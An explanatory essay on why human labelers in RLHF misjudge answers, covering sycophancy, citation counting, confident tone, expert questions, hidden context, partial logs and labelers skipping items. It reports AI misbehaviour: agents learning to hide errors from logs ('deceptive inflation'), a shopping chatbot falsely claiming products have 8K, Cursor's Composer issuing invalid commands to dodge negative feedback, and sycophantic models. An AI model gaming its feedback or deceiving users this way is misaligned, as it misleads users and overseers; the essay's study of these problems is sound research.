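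The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare denial 95% of the time. The falsehood was a full paragraph and the denial a single sentence, so this result may reflect a preference for explanation as much as for agreement. Detailed corrections usually scored above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time.

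Sharma and colleagues also showed each pair of a persuasive falsehood and a detailed correction to five crowdworkers, for 1,330 comparisons in total. The crowdworkers were not allowed to check facts. They tended to choose the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers chart these choices without giving exact rates.

The crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else, so the experiment mainly measures how well people resist a persuasive falsehood, not how they react when a reply confirms their own beliefs. A labeler who writes their own prompts, as some projects require, might find it harder to resist a reply that agrees with them. On the other hand, the experiment's falsehoods were designed and selected to persuade, and ordinary wrong answers are probably less convincing.

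Later research has focused more on the models than on the people judging them. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, a review by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), found that current sycophancy research does not evaluate how people perceive the answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that base models rarely abandon an answer when a user objects, while every model tested after further training sometimes does. This fits the idea that human preferences contribute to the behavior, but the further training also included imitating example answers.

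### Citations that don't support the claim

References are supposed to make an answer easier to check, but a labeler can count them without opening any. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Search Arena*, using a public website where people asked their own questions, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and voted for the better one. The more than 12,000 votes came from these users, not from paid labelers.

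People tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with more votes almost as strongly as supporting ones. Some of the irrelevant pages were loosely related to the subject, so someone who only glanced at them might not have noticed that they didn't support the claim.

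Researchers who vote on scientific answers seem to be more discerning. In *SciArena* (2025), 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training, compared answers to scientific questions. The table compares the two groups of voters. A positive number means people tended to prefer answers with more of the feature, and zero means no association. A value of 0.2 means that if two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the one that is one unit higher on the study's scale for that feature wins about 55% of the time.

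| Feature of the answer | Public voters in Search Arena | Researchers in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, including contradicting ones |
| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Expertise may not explain the whole difference. SciArena also put answers into a standard format and covered only scientific literature, where people may take more care over references. Both studies measured associations, so an answer with more citations may have won because it was also better in other ways.

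Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes with a different statistical model in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They found that the researchers who voted slightly preferred answers with fewer citations but a wider variety of sources, and had no reliable preference for length. In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, annotators with PhD-level expertise were less likely to prefer answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. A missing reference is quick to spot, so this doesn't show that they read the sources. These annotators also strongly favored longer answers. An increase of one standard deviation in the length difference went with a 21-point higher chance of winning.

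Evaluators on another platform, described in *OmniScientist* (2025), consistently preferred literature reviews with more citations. Part of this preference may be reasonable, because a review that cites only five papers has probably left out important work. But the paper suggests that evaluators may have taken the number of references as a sign of authority, since more selective reviews often lost despite deeper analysis.

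These newer studies extend the evidence on citations and length to experts and to models from 2025. None of them varied how confident the answers sounded, so they don't show whether experts would avoid the mistakes Hosking's crowdworkers made.

### When confidence is honest evidence

People who know a subject often speak more plainly about it than people who are guessing, so trusting a confident answer can be sensible. Suppose the more confident answer is right in 70 of the example's 100 pairs instead of 50. The labeler who guesses by confidence now makes about 27 mistakes, compared with 35 for the coin tosser, though about 17 of the 27 still favor the confident answer.

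In the experiment on tone, hidden instructions made models sound confident regardless of how likely they were to be right, which broke any natural link between tone and accuracy. It is therefore fair to object that relying on a confident tone, which misled people in the experiment, might serve them better with ordinary answers.

Labelers can use a model's confident wording to judge accuracy only if that wording reflects how likely the model is to be right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. Before the model was trained to follow instructions, the gap was under 3 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability the model assigned to an answer being true, and 27 points when the model chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". After the training,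 the gaps were 7 and 32 points. Converting phrases into percentages adds some error, but labelers see only the words.

How firmly a model defends an answer can also be a poor guide to its confidence. *AssertBench* (2025) measured models' confidence in various facts, then had a user contradict them. OpenAI's o3-mini had an average confidence of about 89% in the facts it went on to defend and 71% in those it didn't. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 81% and 78%, while GPT-4o mini was on average more confident in the facts it didn't defend. A labeler comparing anonymous models can't tell which of these patterns applies. One model may also have a more assertive style than another. In Hosking's study, Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality.

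Confident wording can also make labelers less likely to check a claim. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,364 people became more confident in their own answers after seeing a model's, especially when the model also stated its confidence. A labeler affected this way may not realize a claim needs looking up.

A model's confidence is most useful to labelers when tests against known answers have shown that its hedges are reliable on the kind of question at hand. Labelers can then start by checking the claims it hedges. But if training rewards confident wording whether or not the answer is right, the model may learn to hedge less even when it is wrong, so those tests would need to be repeated after each round of training.

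## Answers that labelers lack the knowledge or context to judge

An extra hour would do little to help labelers judge some answers. Almost any labeler with an hour and a good source could find out that gravity, not pumps, fills the Panama Canal's locks. But for other answers, the labeler may lack the expertise to follow the argument or the material needed to check it, such as a company's private code. An answer's quality may also depend on what happens later, as when a model recommends a television. Even a labeler who knows the right answer can't tell whether a model's correct answer was a guess.

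### Questions that need an expert

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) built *GPQA*, a multiple-choice exam in biology, physics and chemistry, to study questions that non-experts struggle to check. People who had or were studying for a PhD wrote the questions. Other experts in the same field then tried to answer them, as did non-experts, who had similar qualifications in different fields. The non-experts could search the web freely but not use AI assistants.

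The non-experts spent more than half an hour on each question, on average, and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. If everyone either knew an answer or guessed at random, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts, who scored 65%, knew about 53%. The experts later recognized some of their wrong answers as clear mistakes, so a single expert's answer would have been a poor gold label.

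GPT-4 scored 39% at the time, and newer models have overtaken the experts. The human scores are still informative, because half an hour of searching still can't replace a chemistry degree. More time would help only if the labeler had months or years. However, the questions were designed to be hard, and labelers see many easier ones. Labelers also usually read the model's explanation, which might teach them enough to judge the answer or simply persuade them that it is right.

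Companies can hire experts for subjects like these. If they don't, labelers who aren't allowed to decline a task may have to judge answers they don't understand. In 2024, Google reportedly told contractors not to skip prompts solely because they lacked the expertise.

### A bug that the labeler can't see

Suppose a programmer works on an online shop whose code is private. They tell a model that the checkout crashes for customers who have no discount, and ask for a corrected `final_price` function that uses the company's own `get_discount` function. They don't paste any existing code. Answer A is:

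```python
def final_price(price, customer):
    discount = get_discount(customer)
    if discount is None:
        return price
    return price * (1 - discount)
```

Answer B is identical except for its last line, which is `return price * (1 - discount.rate)`.

The labeler sees two tidy, clearly explained functions that both handle the missing discount. They differ only in the return value they expect from `get_discount`, which is a plain number such as 0.15 in Answer A and an object that stores the number as `rate`, perhaps with an expiry date, in Answer B. Both return types are common, so even an expert has no reason to prefer one answer.

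Anyone with access to the shop's repository (its collection of code files) could settle the question in seconds. The file that defines `get_discount` shows that the function returns an object with a `rate`, so B works. Answer A stops the crash for customers without a discount but makes the checkout crash for every customer who has one, because Python can't subtract that object from 1.

Running the code wouldn't help the labeler. Without `get_discount`, both answers stop with the same error. The labeler could write a stand-in for the missing function, but would have to decide what it returns. If the stand-in returns 0.15, A runs correctly and B crashes, so the wrong answer would look better.

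More time would not help the labeler either, because they need a file they haven't seen. A third answer might be a request to see `get_discount` first. That would serve the user better than A, but a labeler who doesn't know that A is wrong may think the third answer is just incomplete.

Coding agents often work inside the repository and can open the file, which makes A's mistake less likely. But the model may then have had far more context than the labeler who judges its answer.

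### Tests and maintainers

A project's own tests can supply some of the missing context. If the shop had a test for a customer with a discount, answer A would fail it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, relies on tests like this. Its 500 tasks are based on real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code and writes a patch (a set of changes), which must then pass hidden tests.

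OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and removing the flawed ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), so at least 16% of the full benchmark is seriously flawed.

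Most of the flaws came from requirements that the task description left out. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original fix. One test needed a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a working patch that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. The developers behind one task had fixed three bugs together, but the description covered only one.

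A model can sometimes pass an unfair test because its training data included the project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a parameter name from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, which it has since audited too.

A patch can also pass its tests even though people who know the project would reject it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens. In an earlier study, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had its own staff review patches for 18 larger tasks. For the 2026 study, it recruited four active maintainers, who help decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without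 being told whether a person or a model had written each one.

In a METR study, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, which METR measured by having them also review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so even people with the relevant context often disagree about what is good enough.

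Some of the rejected AI patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others did not fix the bug or broke something else, which is closer to a factual error. The models had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which human developers normally can. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests and found valid patches for only one of 27 tasks. This result may not conflict with OpenAI's audit, because a patch can be wrong even when the test it failed was unfair, and OpenAI had deliberately picked tasks that were likely to have problems.

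### When the labeler sees only part of what happened

An agent may run hundreds of commands while the labeler reads only a short log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches a policy in this situation.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can choose to hide error messages from the log. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10 points to the user. A failure with an error message is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −8, because the user doesn't know to fix it. Skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log is empty, the labeler thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried, so they value an empty log at −2.

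| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1 | 4 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −2 |

RLHF trains the policy on what the labeler sees, so the policy learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The trained policy looks better to the labeler than the truly best policy does, and the labeler overestimates its quality by more on average. The labeler in this example is already somewhat suspicious, but hiding errors would be a losing strategy only if they believed that an empty log meant a hidden failure more than 62.5% of the time.

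Overjustification is the opposite problem, in which a policy makes its good work more visible to the labeler but leaves the user worse off. Suppose another installation always works but prints nothing when it succeeds. Doing it quietly is worth 10 points, and doing it with a long log that the user has to scroll through is worth 7. A labeler who sees no output thinks the agent is equally likely to have done the job or skipped it. Skipping it is worth 0, so the labeler values silence at 5 and prefers the long log. The log corrects the labeler's underestimate, but the user gets 7 points of value instead of 10.

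A more trusting labeler may instead reward an agent for skipping the job. If the labeler is 80% sure that silence means success, they value silence at 8, even when the agent is silent because it never tried to install anything. Skipping then scores higher than installing if installing carries any risk of a visible error. In simulations by Lang and colleagues, greater trust made the policy switch from producing long logs to skipping the installation.

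They also proved that whenever the best-looking policy differs from the truly best one, it shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. A policy's apparent value is its true value, plus the labeler's overestimates, minus their underestimates. The best-looking policy has a higher apparent value than the truly best one but a lower true value, so the labeler must overestimate it more (deceptive inflation) or underestimate it less (overjustification). The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that labelers, apart from some random error, choose whatever they believe is better.

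Labelers can't find an error that isn't in the log by reading it for longer. Lang and colleagues tried adjusting the training to account for what labelers can see and what they assume about the rest. This produced the best policy in three of four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF learned the wrong one. But developers would have to know what labelers assume, and even that may not be enough. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers can't infer from labelers' choices how they value those two outcomes separately. Developers could also combine cheaper reviews of logs with some expensive reviews of everything the agent did.

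The simulations were tiny and used artificial labelers. They show that the incentive exists, but not how often it affects real models.

### Consequences that come later

A labeler who judges shopping advice has to predict whether the customer will be happy with the purchase, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, and a larger language model played the customer and gave feedback. Some chatbots received the feedback straight after the conversation, and others received it after the simulated customer had learned how the purchase turned out.

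In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer had it. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the one trained on later feedback said that none did.

Letting real people make bad purchases to collect training data would be slow and hard to justify, so the researchers simulated the outcomes with a language model. The simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims as evidence about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if the simulated outcomes are sometimes wrong.

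The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who made pretend purchases and rated the conversation. Participants gave a second rating after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. The utility score was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
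|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, so labelers who rated the conversations then would have had little chance of picking the better one. Waiting until the product arrived would have helped them, but more time to study the conversation probably would not have helped much.

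Shopping suits this method because the researchers had a table of each product's true features, and customers find out quickly if they bought the wrong thing. But someone who reads the false claim that pumps fill canal locks may never learn that it is wrong. A simulation also can't correct an error if the model running it makes the same one.

### What the model itself knows

In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, Schulman argued that training a model on correct answers can teach it to make things up. He was discussing the stage before preference comparisons, when the model learns to imitate example answers. One example might give "Solo" as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the base model learned this fact in earlier training, it now learns to answer questions using facts it has already learned. If it didn't, it learns to supply a plausible title whether or not it has learned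 the real one. The person writing the example can't tell which will happen.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explained that reinforcement learning should discourage guessing because the policy is scored on answers it writes itself. If most of its guesses are wrong, guessing should score badly overall. This depends on the labeler noticing the wrong guesses. Suppose a labeler gives 1 point to an answer they think is right, −1 to one they think is wrong and 0 to "I don't know". If the labeler is always correct, guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when the guess has a better than 50% chance of being right. If the labeler recognizes every right answer but catches only 60% of wrong ones, that threshold falls to about 17%.

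A commenter on Goldberg's post objected that InstructGPT hallucinated more after RLHF than when it had only been trained to imitate examples. But OpenAI measured this on tasks that gave the model a text to work from, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model has to answer from memory.

Later experiments found that training on unfamiliar facts does cause errors, though not always for the reason Schulman gave. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning and become steadily more prone to hallucinate as they learn them. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the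 new ones. When they trained it only on facts it knew, its accuracy stayed stable.

Kaplan and colleagues used made-up facts to test whether models lose facts they knew because they pick up a habit of guessing. If so, any unfamiliar facts should do similar damage. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. The researchers concluded that new facts mainly interfere with similar ones the model has already stored. This is evidence against guessing as the main reason models lose facts they knew, but it doesn't show how models respond to questions they could never answer, which were Schulman's main concern.

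Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, edited example answers to match what the model could recall. They split volunteers' answers into claims and tested a small base model on each claim with five differently worded questions, allowing two attempts at each question. The model failed to recall about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge. They had another model remove these claims, or replace the answer with a refusal if too little remained.

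They then asked models trained on the original and the edited examples to write biographies of 500 people. The edits raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supported from 36% to 56%. But refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the model trained on the original examples had made false claims. A labeler comparing a refusal with a fluent biography would need to know that the biography was false to see why the refusal might be better.

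A labeler cannot tell whether the model knew an answer just by reading it, however long they spend. They would have to question the model repeatedly, as Becker and colleagues did automatically. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, argues for tools that show how a model understands a situation before people give it feedback.

### Users as labelers

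The shop's programmer has the file that the labeler lacked, and will probably find out soon whether `final_price` works. The company behind the code editor Cursor has trained models on the reactions of such users. Cursor's Tab feature suggests edits as people type, and they press the Tab key to accept one. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company used accepted and rejected suggestions as training data, when the feature was handling over 400 million requests a day.

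In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. Showing a suggestion that has probability *p* of being accepted scores 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. The model therefore learns to show nothing when a suggestion is unlikely to be accepted, and nobody has to determine beforehand what knowledge it has. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

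Accepting a suggestion takes one keystroke, and a user can miss a bug just as a labeler can. For Composer, a model for longer coding tasks, Cursor also looked at what happened after an edit. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that training on users' responses made edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. An edit that stays is better evidence that code is correct than a keystroke is, but Composer usually got its feedback within an hour, and a bug that affects only some customers may take longer to appear.

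Composer also learned ways to avoid negative feedback. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the training in both cases.

Users have their own biases, and their approval helped make one version of GPT-4o sycophantic in 2025. They also often ask about subjects they don't know, which makes them poor judges of the answers. A programmer will notice when the code for a checkout page crashes, but someone who asks how canal locks work has no more reason than a labeler to doubt a false claim that pumps fill them.

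## Skipping an item instead of guessing

A labeler who can't tell which of two answers about a heart drug is correct can guess or decline to choose. In the training data, a guess looks the same as a cardiologist's judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that some recorded choices carry no signal because the annotator had no preference. The effect of declining depends on which options the labeler sees on the screen and how developers handle them.

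### What each option records

| Option | What the labeler may mean | What the reward model usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | The task is broken, or I don't know enough | Nothing |
| "Can't confidently assess" | I tried to judge this and I'm not sure | Nothing, though developers have a record of the doubt |
| Tie | The answers are equally good, or I can't tell | Nothing, or a signal that the two scores should be close |
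| Both bad | Neither answer is acceptable | Nothing |
| Partial rating with a note | I judged the style but not the facts | An ordinary rating, unless someone acts on the note |

Ties are especially hard to interpret. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), the instructions let people comparing video clips choose "equal" either when both clips performed similarly or when they couldn't decide. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a screen with one button for a tie and another for "Both bad / cannot judge". The second button separates being unable to judge from a tie, but combines it with cases where both answers are bad.

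Some developers discard ties, which can remove a lot of data. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), where a fixed rule rather than people compared the answers, dropping ties left only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gave annotators no tie option. Three to five people judged each pair, either saying how much better one answer was or marking "Neither response is valid". A single such mark removed the pair from the dataset. If the judgements averaged out to a tie, the researchers published the pair but did not train their reward model on it.

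Other developers train on ties. The usual formula for turning a score gap into odds doesn't allow ties, so *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts two older formulas that do. In the one Rao and Kupper published in 1967, an answer that scores *d* points more than another wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>α − *d*</sup>), loses with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>α + *d*</sup>), and otherwise ties. A larger α makes ties more common. With α = 1, answers with equal scores tie 46% of the time, and answers three points apart tie 10% of the time.

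Training on a recorded tie moves the reward model's scores for the two answers closer together. This is what developers want if the answers are equally good. But if the labeler chose a tie because they didn't know which dose of a heart drug was safe, the model learns to score a dangerous dose about as highly as a safe one.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) proposes a similar method and lists the lack of real human preference data with ties as a limitation. Public voting sites do collect ties. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three sets of votes, of which 30–40% were draws. Draws were 37% more likely than average on questions that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy, and 35% more likely on very objective ones. Whether the two models had similar overall ratings made little difference. This suggests that many voters chose a draw because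 both answers were fine, not because they couldn't judge them. However, these voters asked the questions themselves, while paid labelers don't choose the questions they work on.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that 18.7% of votes on such a site were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Neither option means "I can't tell", so a voter who can't tell has to use one of them, pick a winner anyway or not vote.

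### Google's rule for Gemini contractors

In December 2024, Google reportedly stopped letting some of the contractors who evaluated its Gemini models skip prompts outside their expertise, and asked them for partial ratings instead. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. TechCrunch broke the story after seeing internal guidelines, which Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes. The old guidelines told contractors without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to "please skip this task". The new ones said, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge," and told contractors to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field.

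Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a specialized cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific background could skip under the old rule. Under the new rule, contractors could skip a task only if essential information was missing, such as the whole prompt or response, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms to review. One contractor objected that they thought the point of skipping "was to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

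Google told Engadget that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help the company measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new rule shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because contractors were to rate only the parts they understood.

That defense works if Google keeps ratings of style separate from ratings of facts, or uses the notes to filter out uninformed ratings. If a contractor gives a single overall rating, it may depend largely on the layout and tone of the cardiology answer. Google did not explain in its statement what happens to the notes. Even if Google uses the ratings only to measure Gemini's quality, uninformed ratings could mislead the company about Gemini's accuracy.

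Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week, which tests whether answers are accurate according to a supplied text. The benchmark would not catch a mistake in a cardiology answer the model gave from memory.

Later reporting has focused on working conditions, and it isn't clear whether the 2024 rule still applies. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, drawing on a Guardian investigation, describes raters being pressed to meet tight deadlines while guidelines changed rapidly. The Nation (2025) reports that GlobalLogic workers released a letter in April 2025 demanding better pay parity and job security. According to Allwork.Space's *Hundreds of Google AI workers fired as company clamps down on organizing* (2025), more than 200 contractors then lost their jobs in at least two rounds of cuts. Many workers allege that the cuts were a response to their protests. The dismissed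 "super raters" often had advanced degrees.

Google's contractors were under time pressure before the rule against skipping items. When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* relayed a Bloomberg report about contractors who reviewed its answers at great speed for as little as $14 an hour. Deadlines make a ban on skipping more harmful, because a contractor who must rate an unfamiliar subject needs extra time to look things up.

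### How often labelers skip

Labelers in published studies skip items fairly rarely. OpenAI's code reviewers declined only 4% of the tasks that McAleese and colleagues gave them. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020), professional annotators wrote sentences based on short texts and could skip any text they found unusable. They skipped between 2.5% and 10% of the texts, depending on the version of the task, usually because the text was garbled or too technical.

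Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave Google DeepMind's labelers both a skip button and a "Can't confidently assess" rating, but asked them to try to avoid both. The researchers counted "Can't confidently assess" as an incorrect answer. That is a reasonable way to measure how many items people can judge, but it doesn't distinguish labelers who were unsure from those who were wrong.

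Some people skip much more than others. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) had annotators sort consumer complaints into six categories, such as mortgages and student loans, and told them they could abstain if they weren't sure. Ten annotators saw the same 3,000 or so complaints, but their abstention rates ranged from about 3% to 25%. The difference must come from the annotators, but the rates don't show whether the frequent skippers knew less, were more honest about their doubts or wanted to finish sooner.

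A low skip rate also doesn't mean that labelers know enough. The labeler in the canal task found it plausible that pumps fill the locks, so they had no reason to skip. A skip button can remove guesses that labelers know are guesses, but it leaves their confident mistakes in the data.

### Skipping and guessing in 1,000 comparisons

Suppose a labeler receives 1,000 comparisons, each with one right and one wrong answer. They know enough to judge 700, and get 90% of those right. They can't judge the other 300, and in 60% of these the answer that sounds more confident is wrong.

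| What the labeler does with the 300 hard comparisons | Labels | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips them | 700 | 630 (90%) | 70 |
| Guesses at random | 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 220 |
| Chooses the more confident answer | 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 250 |

The two ways of guessing differ by only three percentage points in accuracy, but choosing by confidence again produces systematic errors. A labeler who guesses this way picks the confident answer in all 300 hard comparisons, although it is right in only 120, so all 180 added errors favor the confident answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a labeler who isn't making an effort as one who labels at random, which matches the second row of the table but not the third.

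Labelers may fail to recognize some hard comparisons. If they skip only 150 of the 300 and pick the more confident answer in the other 150, they produce 850 labels, of which 81% are correct. These labels still include 90 errors that favor the confident answer.

Skipping can throw away useful information too. Suppose five labelers are unsure about the hard comparisons, but each would be right 60% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right 68% of the time, whereas if they all skip, the developers learn nothing. The case for skipping is therefore strongest when labelers would do no better than a coin toss or would tend to make the same mistake.

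### Why skipped items are not a random sample

The 700 labels from the labeler who skips are 90% correct, but they are all about subjects the labeler knows. If developers replaced the missing 300 with more comparisons the labeler can judge, they would have 1,000 labels at the same accuracy but still none on the hard questions.

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, measured this effect in the consumer-complaint data. They ranked the complaints by a statistical classifier's uncertainty about their category. Annotators labeled 97.2% of the least uncertain tenth and 82.7% of the most uncertain tenth, so they were about six times as likely to skip a complaint in the most uncertain group.

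A reward model scores every answer, so on subjects that labelers skipped it has to extrapolate from the ones they didn't. If the confident answer is right in 70% of the 700 easier comparisons, a labeler who judges these with 90% accuracy will choose it about 66% of the time, mostly because it is correct. But a reward model that learns to favor confidence from these labels may apply the same preference to the hard questions, where the confident answer is usually wrong. Skipping keeps the 180 misleading labels out of the data, but doesn't teach the reward model that the hard questions are different.

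The reward model's scores may not reveal the problem either. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gap between reward models' scores for two answers was about as large when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed. The study didn't cover skipped items, but it suggests that a large score gap is weak evidence that people could judge the question.

Developers can learn from skips if they record them. If people tend to skip cases close to the line between two categories, a skip is a clue about where that line is. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan built a method that uses this clue to choose which items to send for labeling. In a simulation where people usually declined to label ambiguous items, two methods that selected the most ambiguous items got labels for only about 20% of their requests, compared with about 40% for methods that accounted for skipping.

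Learning from skips helped only slightly on real data. After 600 requests for labels beyond a starting set of 300, the method that learned from skips had an error rate of 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for a method that only accounted for the lower chance of getting a label. The researchers replaced every label an annotator gave with the correct category, so the test did not include labeling mistakes.

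There is little direct evidence on skipping in RLHF. No published experiment seems to have trained reward models on the same prompts with and without a skip option, then compared the resulting policies on the questions labelers skipped.

### Sending skipped items to experts

The GlobalLogic contractor assumed that a skipped task would go to someone better qualified. In the 1,000-comparison example, if experts judged the 300 skipped items with 80% accuracy, 87% of the 1,000 labels would be correct. If an expert label costs five times as much as an ordinary one, and the project still pays labelers for the items they skip, sending skipped items to experts costs 2.5 times as much as using ordinary labelers alone. Having experts judge everything would cost five times as much.

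Expertise won't help with every skipped item. In the earlier example of the online shop, even a senior programmer couldn't choose between the two versions of `final_price` without seeing the company's code. A project that asks labelers why they skipped an item can send the cardiology question to a doctor, find the missing file for the programmer and delete the broken task.

Another approach is to assign experts before anyone has to skip, which doesn't rely on people to notice what they don't know. For Wang and colleagues' dataset, annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. However, a degree in a broad field is only a rough guide to whether someone can judge a particular question.

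A learning system could also choose whom to ask. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that can either act on its current estimate of what people value or pay a human teacher to compare two items. Each teacher has a price and a reliability, β. A teacher prefers an item worth *U*<sub>1</sub> to one worth *U*<sub>2</sub> with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−β(*U*<sub>1</sub> − *U*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>), so teachers make more mistakes when the items are close in value.

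In one example from Freedman and colleagues, the system recommends research papers using three professors as teachers, with reliabilities of 0, 0.01 and 50. If one kind of paper is worth 8 and another is worth 1, the first professor chooses at random, the second picks the better kind 52% of the time and the third almost always does. The system plans several steps ahead, weighing what it could learn from each teacher against the downside of asking. It outperformed methods that asked for feedback only during a fixed period, and it did better when it could choose a specific teacher. The earlier *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumed that developers already knew each teacher's reliability, while Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate it from people's choices.

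These methods are still far from a working system for checking facts. A teacher's reliability can't be negative, so the model can't represent a labeler who does worse than chance because they trust the confident answer. Each teacher has a single reliability for every subject, so a cardiologist is assumed to be as reliable about canal locks as about heart drugs. The researchers also deliberately kept the problem small enough for the system to update its estimates exactly, which is not possible for a reward model the size of a language model.

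### Paying people to skip honestly

Whether labelers use a skip button honestly depends partly on how they are paid. If a project pays only for completed judgements, a labeler earns nothing for a skipped item and so has a reason to guess. But if an "unsure" answer pays as much as a definite one, labelers may choose it every time, as *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) warns.

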